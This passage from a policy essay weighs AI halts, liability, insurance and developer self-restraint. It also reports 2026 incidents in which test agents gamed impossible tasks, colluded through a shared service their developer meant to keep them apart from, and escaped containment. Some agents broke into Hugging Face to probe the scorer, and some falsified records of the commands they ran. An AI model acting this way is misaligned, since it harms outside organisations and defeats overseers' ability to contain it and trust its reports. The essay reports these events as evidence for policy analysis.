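Steven Koonin, a former chief scientist at BP and American energy official, doubts that any of this could work worldwide. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, he compares controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Weapons inspectors can count uranium, visit enrichment plants and detect the tremors from a test. But an AI inspector outside a data centre can't tell whether its machines are training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and researchers have published the main methods for making one.

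Koonin says a determined person may need only a credit card and a cloud computing account. His example, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), is far smaller than the systems Yudkowsky wants to stop, which need huge numbers of specialised chips. Yudkowsky wants to supervise all of those chips because inspectors could look for them without knowing what each one was computing. This would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also bring weather forecasters and advertisers under supervision.

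Many libertarians fear that enforcing a halt or cap would require watching everyone's computers. Yudkowsky points out that the world slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without subjecting every citizen to inspections. Most people would never notice a law against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips.

This answer is strongest at the start of a ban and weakens as dangerous systems become cheaper to build. Buterin mentions a leading model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for only about $6 million. Suppose the cost of building a dangerous system started at $1 billion and fell tenfold every two years. Inspectors would have to look for $1 million projects after six years and $10,000 projects after ten. A ban meant to last for decades could lead to the surveillance that libertarians fear, while a cut lasting one or two years probably wouldn't.

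### Whether rivals would comply

Koonin expects governments to keep an agreement only while doing so requires little sacrifice. AI offers military power as well as wealth, so the temptation to cheat would grow as the technology improved. He also thinks democracies would comply visibly while secretive dictatorships did as they liked. In his view, regulation that slowed only the West would be "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

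Yudkowsky answers that the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but still cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither wanted a nuclear war. Koonin replies in effect that nuclear restraint worked only where the United States and its allies kept pressing particular countries. Limiting AI, unlike giving up the bomb, would also mean giving up benefits such as better cancer tests, so doctors, farmers and software developers would all press their governments to abandon the limit.

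Much of this disagreement depends on the probability of disaster. Each government has a reason to cheat on an agreement if superintelligence gives power to whoever builds it first, but even a selfish government has a strong reason not to build something that would kill everyone, itself included. The hardest case is in between, such as when a ruler sees a 50 per cent chance of dominating the world and a 5 per cent chance of destroying it. He might well take the gamble, so an agreement would have to restrain him as well as rulers who were frightened enough not to build it.

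Koonin's colleague Niall Ferguson, a historian, is more hopeful and proposes an agreement between the United States and China based on AI arms control. Koonin prefers narrower agreements, such as bans on AI for designing biological weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. At home, he would make frontier developers keep records of their models' abilities, tests and failures for a government body to inspect. He would also spend more on defences and on research into how AI systems work, and keep America in the lead. This would help against misuse, but it would do much less to address the concern that the leading developer is itself likely to lose control of its AI.

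### A power that could be captured

A body that can stop everyone else's AI might keep the technology for itself. Under Yudkowsky's treaty, the supervised data centres would contain nearly all the chips suitable for advanced AI, so a government that captured the supervisors would have a monopoly. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz acknowledges that it is worrying to give any group the means to steer the world's path. He reasonably concludes that people should work out the best way to do it, but he leaves the design open.

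Buterin expects ordinary safety laws to exempt a government's own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. His switch would make such an exemption hard to arrange, because its signatures work for every chip or for none. But the design is only partial, since all three bodies have to sign and any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing. A government that controlled one of them could threaten to refuse in a trade dispute. A country that secretly made chips without the lock could keep its AI running while everyone else's stopped.

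Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* reports that in March 2026 Buterin distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, an ally to which he had given a large amount of cryptocurrency in 2021. He feared that well-funded political campaigns could produce "authoritarian and fragile" solutions. For example, a campaign might start by banning open models and end by helping one trusted company dominate the world. He still praised a declaration the Institute supports about keeping humans in charge of AI.

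### The same danger without a halt

Supporters of limits reply that leaving AI unregulated could also produce a monopoly. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a company that starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead if all developers' systems improve exponentially at the same rate, but that the gap widens if more capable systems improve at a faster rate.

In a simple model, each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. The leader starts with 1.1 units of capability and the follower with 1. When the follower reaches 5 units, the leader has about 9, and when the follower reaches 10, the leader has 110. A real lead might shrink if rivals copied the leader's methods or if growth slowed. The model shows only that competition today doesn't guarantee competition later.

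Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* argues that laissez-faire may lead to the world government that classical liberals fear if people in the AI industry are building the means to create a *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom many of them have read, used that word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the classical liberal in him was intrigued by AI performing core functions of the state, while the conservative in him was afraid. But he told Compact that he considers a singleton unlikely and that a better comparison is the Industrial Revolution, which remade people's lives without their consent and still left them better off.

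In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz weighs the dangers of a world with one dominant AI power against those of a world with many. Dispersing the technology makes a dictatorship less likely, but it also gives more people the chance to make a fatal mistake.

A libertarian therefore has to compare two risks to freedom. Suppose that without a halt, the chance of extinction is 30 per cent, and the chance of dictatorship if people survive is 10 per cent. The chance of being alive and free is then 63 per cent. A halt might cut the chance of extinction to 10 per cent but raise the chance of dictatorship among the survivors to 40 per cent. The chance of being alive and free would fall to 54 per cent, even though humanity would be more likely to survive. On these invented figures, a halt makes freedom more likely only if it keeps the chance of dictatorship below 30 per cent.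 Someone might still choose a halt above that level because people have overthrown dictatorships before, although none of those dictatorships had an advanced AI system to defend it.

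## Can courts and insurers deter a catastrophe?

A halt is much harder to justify if the threat of being sued already gives developers enough reason to prevent a catastrophe. Supporters of existing law and of heavier liability both depend on that threat. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared it with safety rules and found that four things mainly decide which works better:

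- whether companies or officials know more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it did
- whether anyone would sue
- how much each system costs to run

He thought societies had broadly chosen sensibly between the two, leaving typical accidents mostly to the courts and regulating activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. A frontier AI developer might cause either kind of harm, so an approach that suits a warehouse of spoiled vaccines may not suit a pandemic.

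### Who knows more about the risk

Developers know far more than officials about their own models. This favours liability, because developers can act on what they know without waiting for a rule.

The advantage shrinks when the danger is a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like a *winner's curse*, in which the companies most eager to release models are those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 a year. A company worth $800 billion that knew this would expect to lose up to $800 million a year in court. A rival of the same size that mistakenly thought the chance was one in 100,000 would expect to lose only $8 million, so it would release its model sooner and spend less on safeguards. A safety rule would bind both companies, although the officials who wrote it could misjudge the odds too.

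How well liability works also depends on what victims know. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell says liability may work better than regulation when victims naturally learn how they were harmed, and worse when the state has to search for the cause. A warehouse owner whose refrigerators stop can call in an investigator, but she has no way to learn that an AI developer ignored an alarming test six months earlier. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*, a 1987 article in the free-market *Cato Journal*, makes a similar point about pollution, since people don't always know that their water contains a carcinogen.

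### Who would sue, and at what cost

A person who knows who harmed her may still decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. If an AI agent stole $200 from each of ten million people, the total loss would be $2 billion, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $200. American courts solve part of this problem by allowing class actions, in which one case covers many victims. Class actions help less when the victims live in many countries, or when the harm is something like election interference, which van der Merwe and colleagues say is hard to translate into injury or property damage.

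When companies often avoid paying for the harm they cause, economists' standard correction is to raise the damages. Shavell explains that if the chance that a company has to pay is *q*, the damages should be 1/*q* times the harm. But as with Weil's near-miss damages, the award can exceed what the company is worth. If a developer did $40 billion of harm and had only a one-in-25 chance of losing in court, the right award would be $1 trillion. A company worth $800 billion could pay for the harm but not the award.

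Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other expenses come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But these expenses arise only after somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to inspect companies that would never have hurt anyone. That is a strong reason to have courts rather than regulators oversee the millions of businesses that use AI.

The cost of inspections matters much less for frontier AI developers, because there are so few of them. Inspecting them all for $500 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody knows whether inspections would achieve that, but their cost is unlikely to be the main objection.

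### What a company worth $800 billion ignores

The strongest reason to doubt that liability can deter a catastrophe is that no company could pay for one. In Ball's example in Hyperdimensional, a developer worth $800 billion could pay at most 16 per cent of the damage from a $5 trillion cyberattack. The other 84 per cent wouldn't affect its decisions, however strict the law was.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how a company behaves when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Let *x* be the amount it spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Society does best when the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. But if *y* is smaller than *h*, a strictly liable company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*, so it usually spends too little on care.

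The size of the gap depends partly on the legal standard. Suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of Ball's $5 trillion attack from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, and a court would consider the company negligent for omitting it.

| | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Most it is worth spending on the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
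| The company, under strict liability | $800 million | $160 million | $640 million |
| The company, under negligence | $800 million | Nothing | $800 million |

If the precaution cost $700 million, the company would take it under negligence but not under strict liability, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence, whereas a strictly liable one still has to pay if its precautions fail. This is awkward for Weil, who prefers strict liability partly because he worries about catastrophes. If the precaution cost $2 billion, the company would refuse it under either standard, although everyone together would gain twice that amount.

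Negligence has two disadvantages that partly offset this. First, as Weil complains, the court doesn't consider whether the company should have built the model at all, so a careful company can ignore the $1 billion of expected harm that remains. Second, the court has to know which precautions were worth taking, while under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. Someone who chose liability because officials know too little about AI would then be relying on judges and juries to know more.

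Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from doing useful things. They suggest that society may gain by setting safety standards in advance and reducing or removing the penalties for companies that comply. Ball's proposal to give certified developers legal protection follows the same logic. Unlike most arguments for regulation, this one should appeal to people who want more innovation, though it depends on good standards.

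A company's inability to pay for the harm it causes doesn't prove that regulation would work better than liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell compared the two when regulators know too little about the risk and companies might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Either could be better, but using both was generally better than relying on one. For an AI developer, that could mean a few rules against the largest harms and lawsuits for the harms it can afford to pay for.

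### Why shareholders don't make up the difference

The owners of an AI company may be able to pay much more than the company can. But under *limited liability*, a shareholder can lose only what she paid for her shares, so victims can't take her house even if the company can't pay all it owes them. Some libertarians object to this rule because accident victims, unlike banks that lend to the company, didn't accept it in advance.

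Victims probably couldn't collect $800 billion either. Much of an AI company's market value comes from the future profits investors expect, and those expectations would collapse after a catastrophe. The company would still own chips and data centres, but lenders who had taken them as security would usually have first claim.

The shareholders would still lose their $800 billion, which is what matters for deterrence. But they would probably lose most of it even if nobody sued, because customers would leave and governments would intervene. The threat of a lawsuit therefore adds little deterrence.

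Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay for its subsidiary. Shavell thinks this reduces risk if the parent has money of its own to lose and can control what the subsidiary does. A developer owned by a large technology company might therefore be easier to deter than an independent one.

Companies can respond to greater liability by shifting risky work to other firms. In 1990, when Congress was about to remove most limits on liability for oil spills, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would ship less oil to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. An AI company facing unlimited liability could similarly let a small firm with few assets run its riskiest model.

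A prison sentence is harder to shift to another firm than damages are. Shavell notes that criminal penalties can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. An executive also can't escape jail by letting the company go bankrupt. But a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person committed a crime, which would be difficult if hundreds of employees had each made a small mistake.

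### Why companies buy too little insurance

An insurer could pay victims when a company can't, but companies have little reason to buy enough insurance for that. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm. If he insures against all of it, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear, so he may sensibly buy less insurance, or none.

In Ball's example, if the $5 trillion attack had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a fair premium would be $5 billion. The company would spend $4.2 billion of that to protect other people, which its directors would struggle to explain to shareholders.

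The state could make insurance compulsory, as Weil proposes. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) found that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't. His earlier article illustrates the danger with an electric utility that has $200 million and must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, better training won't lower the premium, and the insurer will pay for any accident. Without insurance, the utility would at least have its own $200 million at risk.

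An AI insurer would face both situations. It could check fairly easily whether a developer keeps a dangerous model on a separate network, but it would find it much harder to tell whether engineers read that network's warnings carefully or just dismiss them.

The insurer also has to be able to pay. An insurer with $50 billion that sold $5 trillion of cover would be as judgment-proof as its customer. The largest policies Weil knew of covered about $10 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the damage in Ball's example.

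### What nuclear power's insurance shows

Nuclear power has the longest record of insurance against a rare disaster. In the 1950s, American insurers would offer only about $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, and companies were reluctant to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and barred claims above the total.

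The industry now provides the cover itself, in two layers. A plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion. Victims can't claim more than this from the industry, although the Act commits Congress to consider what else to do for them.

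Free-market critics call the cap a subsidy, as the economist Anthony Heyes has argued in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion. An American accident on that scale would leave about $174 billion uncovered. If each reactor had a one in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the cap would spare the industry about $1.7 million in expected costs per reactor annually, help that companies building solar farms don't get. At one in 10,000, the saving would be about $17 million.

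Defenders of the Act can reply that most reactor owners couldn't pay $190 billion anyway. Without the Act, the victims of an accident caused by a utility worth $10 billion could collect at most $10 billion beyond any insurance. The Act gives them $16 billion, and they don't have to compete with the utility's other creditors for it. This is better for the victims, but it weakens the deterrent effect of lawsuits, because the utility would lose its reactor and pay its share of the common fund but keep most of its other wealth.

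The common fund gives reactor owners a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for a careless competitor's accident. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant. But a federal agency also licenses reactors and can shut them down, so the good safety record since 1979 is weak evidence of how well insurance would work without a regulator.

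A similar fund for AI would have fewer members and a larger possible loss. If five developers each promised $100 billion, they could cover a tenth of a $5 trillion catastrophe. They would also have to raise the money just after the catastrophe had frightened investors away from the entire industry. A reactor owner can still sell electricity after someone else's accident, but an AI company might not be able to sell anything if its models shared the flaw that caused the disaster.

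### When insurers prevent accidents

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout tries to explain why insurers sometimes make their customers safer and sometimes don't. Insurance makes a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, an effect called *moral hazard*. Insurers try to counteract this by inspecting customers, requiring precautions, and charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. Some also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Insurance makes accidents rarer than liability alone would only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

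Trout expects insurers to do the most good where companies would otherwise be especially careless, for example because they couldn't pay for the damage, expect the government to rescue them or have an overconfident founder. Trout expects less benefit for small accidents and for those that hurt a company's own customers, because market pressure already discourages these to some extent.

He thinks frontier AI has several of the problems that insurers might correct. Developers are racing for market share, and many of them are young companies with optimistic founders. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and competitors can then use the results for free. A serious accident at one company would damage the reputation of all the others, but no company takes that fully into account. An insurer that covered the whole industry would lose money if any developer were careless, so it could pay for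 research that no single developer would fund.

But Trout also describes how insurers have failed. Some have charged too little for risky policies to win customers. Others have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information instead of preventing accidents. If several companies competed to insure AI developers, the developers could choose whichever one asked the fewest questions, just as they might choose the most lenient verifier under Ball's plan.

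Trout therefore proposes that one specialised insurer cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He rejects a broader rule requiring every developer to buy some insurance from any insurer it chooses. Ideally the insurer would be a *mutual*, owned by its customers. A developer couldn't satisfy the law by setting up an insurer that covered only itself, since that would just move its own money between accounts.

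This insurer would suit his capped strict liability, under which victims could sue only the developer. It would know whose behaviour to watch and the most it might have to pay, and it wouldn't have to argue fault in court. But if the cap were $50 billion, the plan would work against a $5 trillion catastrophe only if the precautions that prevent a $50 billion accident also made the larger one less likely.

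Compulsory cover would look even more like regulation if there were only one insurer. A developer that the insurer turned down could not get cover elsewhere, and if the insurer were a mutual, its members might use that power to keep out a new rival.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents. He therefore has an interest in the conclusion, although the company didn't pay for the research. His case also rests partly on his judgement of how insurers will behave in a market that barely exists.

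### What the first AI lawsuits show

The best-known lawsuits against AI companies concern teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including some that treated the chatbot app as a product. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so no jury decided how careful they should have been.

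The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. They argue that OpenAI owed reasonable care to every user it could foresee, including vulnerable children. OpenAI answered in court that he had misused ChatGPT and that it hadn't caused his death.

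Both companies changed their products after the families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and two months later Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Journalists and legislators were also pressing for changes, so the lawsuits can't be credited with all of this. Still, the companies acted without anyone first having to write a rule about chatbots for teenagers, which is roughly what supporters of liability predict.

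Most Americans seem to want companies to face such claims. In a poll by The Argument, 79 per cent said that AI companies definitely or probably should be liable if someone follows a chatbot's advice and comes to harm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng disagrees, comparing an AI model to an electric motor, whose maker can't know whether a customer will put it in a blender or a guided bomb. The Argument replies that a chatbot is a finished product, the result of thousands of design decisions that its developer could make more or less responsibly. This reply is persuasive for an app the developer controls, but less so for an open model that someone else has retrained.

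Like FIRE, The Argument warns that broad liability would block useful answers. If companies were liable for any medical advice, for instance, their chatbots might stop telling people to go to hospital.

These cases are poor evidence about trillion-dollar harms. A $1 billion judgment against an $800 billion company would take about an eighth of 1 per cent of its value. The company could pay, and it would have a strong reason to avoid another. The families also knew whom to sue and could read the chatbots' messages. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might never find out which model had helped, or whether the attacker could have managed without it.

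Insurers have become more cautious about AI while these cases have been going through the courts. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. Insurers find the risk hard to price because they have few past claims to learn from and because a fault in one popular model could hurt thousands of their customers on the same day. Their caution doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe.

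Exclusions could make some companies more careful, but only about losses they can afford. On Shavell's analysis, a company that has to pay for its own accidents has more to lose than one whose insurer pays without checking its precautions. For larger losses, an exclusion removes an insurer that might have inspected the company, without giving the company any more to lose.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 would be more useful to an insurer than the chatbot cases, because they involved systems acting outside their developers' control. But the victims' losses were small, so any claims would be too. An insurer could use a series of such claims to estimate how often agents escape. To price coverage for a catastrophe, it would also need to know what fraction of those escapes might cause trillions of dollars of damage, which it couldn't learn from settlements over minor break-ins.

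## Do developers restrain themselves, and can their errors be survived?

If courts and insurers can't make a developer fear a trillion-dollar loss, safety depends heavily on how careful the developer chooses to be. People who trust markets expect companies to protect their reputations and to learn from small failures before causing a large one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The two companies' actions before and after those break-ins are the best evidence so far on whether these expectations are right.

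### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in closed test environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve a hidden code. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and that some discovered they could leave notes for one another in a service OpenAI provided for downloading software. About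 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the answers, which were hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI apparently hadn't built that check, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone. Some agents also found a way to make the record of their work show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale.

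OpenAI published its own technical report in August. The dates in it matter more to the argument about self-restraint than the attack does, because the trouble had begun two months earlier.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | One team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a hacking test | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
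| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service after taking control of it | Took the service offline and added restrictions |
| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through a different flaw | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | | Connected its agents with the break-in, four days after Hugging Face had announced it, and stopped the test |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

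OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals. Its staff told the maker of the shared service about the flaw and closed the route the agents had used, but the managers in charge of incident response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. The tests resumed two days after OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over part of its own system, and a day later other agents got out another way.

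Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others. This doesn't show that its executives were indifferent to the danger. A good reputation gives a company reason to prevent an embarrassing accident, but whoever is on duty still has to recognise one coming.

OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic presents itself as dedicated to building safe AI, so it had more reputation to lose than most companies. Two rivals made similar mistakes within a few months, which suggests that the cause wasn't just one careless team.

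### What the companies gave up

After the break-ins, both companies slowed some of their work, although no regulator had ordered them to. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the training for its next products for two weeks, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. In September, after more incidents, OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

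Someone who thinks markets and existing law are enough can find much support in this record. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, seems to agree, even though his own company was the victim of an AI cyberattack. In Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026), he says existing law on cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs to be enforced and adapted. But he wants penalties to reflect the risk an attack poses to society as well as the damage it does. Ordinary damages don't reflect that risk, so his view is closer to Weil's than it first appears.

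The strongest evidence of restraint is that OpenAI shelved a model because of what its own tests had found. The other pauses came after agents had already got out. A company that cared only about next month's sales would probably have released the model.

OpenAI's reasons for holding back are less clear. By September, members of both parties in Congress were discussing compulsory safety tests, incident reports and "kill switches", so OpenAI had good reason to look responsible. If fear of new laws explains part of the restraint, the pauses don't show how companies would behave once that fear had passed.

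Customers don't seem to have applied much of the pressure. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI's revenue was running above $40 billion a year, and Axios put the figure near $70 billion at the end of September. The second number came from unnamed sources, and the two may not measure quite the same thing. Revenue might also have grown faster without the scandal. Still, these figures would be surprising if customers had left in large numbers.

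OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave. According to OpenAI, the break-in didn't affect their data or the products they were using. The harm fell on another company, and economists would expect customers to do little about such an externality. Reputation may work better with OpenAI's staff, its investors and politicians, who have their own reasons to worry about what its agents do to strangers.

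### Why a company won't stop alone

In February 2026, before any of this became public, Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A law like California's SB 53, which makes developers follow the frameworks they publish, wouldn't have prevented the change, because Anthropic made it openly.

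A company with a lead is an exception because it can pause briefly and stay ahead. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If it pauses for two weeks to repair its test environment, it is still three and a half months ahead. If it pauses for six months to solve a harder problem, the rival overtakes it and builds an equally dangerous model two months before the leader does. The leader's six-month pause therefore delays the first such model by only four months. If both companies paused for six months, the delay would be the full six months and the leader would keep its lead.

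A company can pause briefly on its own much more easily than it can pause for a long time. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, as far as anyone has reported, and mostly gave engineers time to fix particular faults. They are good evidence that developers will accept small delays, but not that they would accept large ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds much the same view of his own industry. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked for limits on the speed of development that would apply to everyone. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) quotes him describing "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In July, employees of AI companies had asked for coordination for the same reason in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

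Amodei proposed three steps, which The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) summarises in order to attack. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would then coordinate, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements, verifiable by inspectors, with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By December Amodei had turned to lawmakers with an article that RealClearPolitics lists as *Proposed Principles for AI Legislation*.

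Critics suspect that large companies want rules that would hold back smaller rivals. But even a self-interested chief executive can be right that his company would lose by stopping alone, and the arithmetic above does not depend on his motives. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, welcomed the industry's statements but called them "just words" from companies that had mostly charged ahead.

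Some defenders of markets argue that developers don't need a rule to stop them from risking their own lives. This is less reassuring if some developers don't think the danger is tiny. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, agreed with the warning and put the chance at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic is still building more capable models.

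People can rationally keep working while believing this. If an engineer thinks that rivals would create the same 10 per cent risk without her, resigning makes her no safer, and she may hope to lower the risk by staying. Fear of death gives her a reason to want everyone to stop, but hardly any to resign before others do.

After the November elections, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of a self-improving AI and called for the whole industry to act very differently. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, broadly agreed but pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down.

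### How likely a catastrophe is

How much these questions matter depends on how great the danger is. Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the methods behind modern AI, said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Miron reports in *Will AI Destroy the World?* that Hinton puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent.

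Miron, a libertarian economist, compares such warnings with one from 1946, when a committee led by Albert Einstein said nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". The Blaze cites a more recent example from 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director and the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it might produce fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive and did no great harm. Huddleston likewise trusts people's record of managing new technology.

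These examples are a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain of disaster, but a much weaker reason to doubt an estimate of 10 per cent. Even if experts had correctly given each of seven independent dangers a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, there would be a 48 per cent chance that none of them did. The historical record is also bound to look reassuring, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

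Hinton's number is a judgment, though, since he has no past AI takeovers to count. Other researchers who know the field well think the chance is close to zero. Someone could reasonably give him only one chance in 20 of being right. If she took the lower end of his range and assumed there was no danger if he was wrong, she would still face a risk of one in 200 over thirty years. To get down to one in a million, she would have to be almost certain he was wrong.

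In his 2023 essay *Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as important as AI, just as nobody in the fifteenth century could foresee the effects of the printing press. He argued that stories of doom are easier to tell in detail than stories of success, because destroying things is simpler than building them, and that people who keep arguing about doom can convince themselves they know where AI is heading. He thought every particular future was unlikely, including extinction, and that people should go ahead with AI.

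Cowen's argument that nobody can foresee what AI will do is a strong objection to precise forecasts, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because it also applies to forecasts that people will survive. He needs some other reason to go ahead, such as a general presumption in favour of innovation. A libertarian may well hold that presumption, but our ignorance about AI doesn't support it.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that people could use AI to do terrible damage, but argues that the debate has focused too much on extinction. The article appeared in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine whose writers have spent years disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and its title refers to the habit of giving the probability of disaster as a single number. It cites a 2025 study by the research institute RAND, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough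 usable warheads. Such a war might still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

For most positions in this debate, that concession matters more than the article's scepticism about extinction. The case for a halt depends heavily on how likely extinction is, but the case for narrow regulation doesn't, because even a pandemic that killed 50 million people would cause more damage than a developer could pay for.

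### How much warning there would be

Trial and error can work for a dangerous technology if its dangers appear gradually. The economist John Cochrane said on a Cato Institute podcast that early aeroplanes were dangerous too, but Orville Wright didn't need a regulator to tell him how to set the flaps. People made flying safer by fixing problems as they found them. Cochrane thinks people can deal with AI's problems the same way, "in real time if and when they occur".

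Cochrane was mainly discussing a letter about jobs, and his argument is convincing on that subject because unemployment rises over months or years and governments publish the figures as it rises. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company about three days after a new escape, and OpenAI took another week to find out.

A slow spread of AI through the economy wouldn't necessarily prevent a sudden accident. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will take decades to transform society because inventing methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. That may be right about hospitals and law firms, but the break-in at Hugging Face didn't depend on adoption. It was carried out mainly by an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

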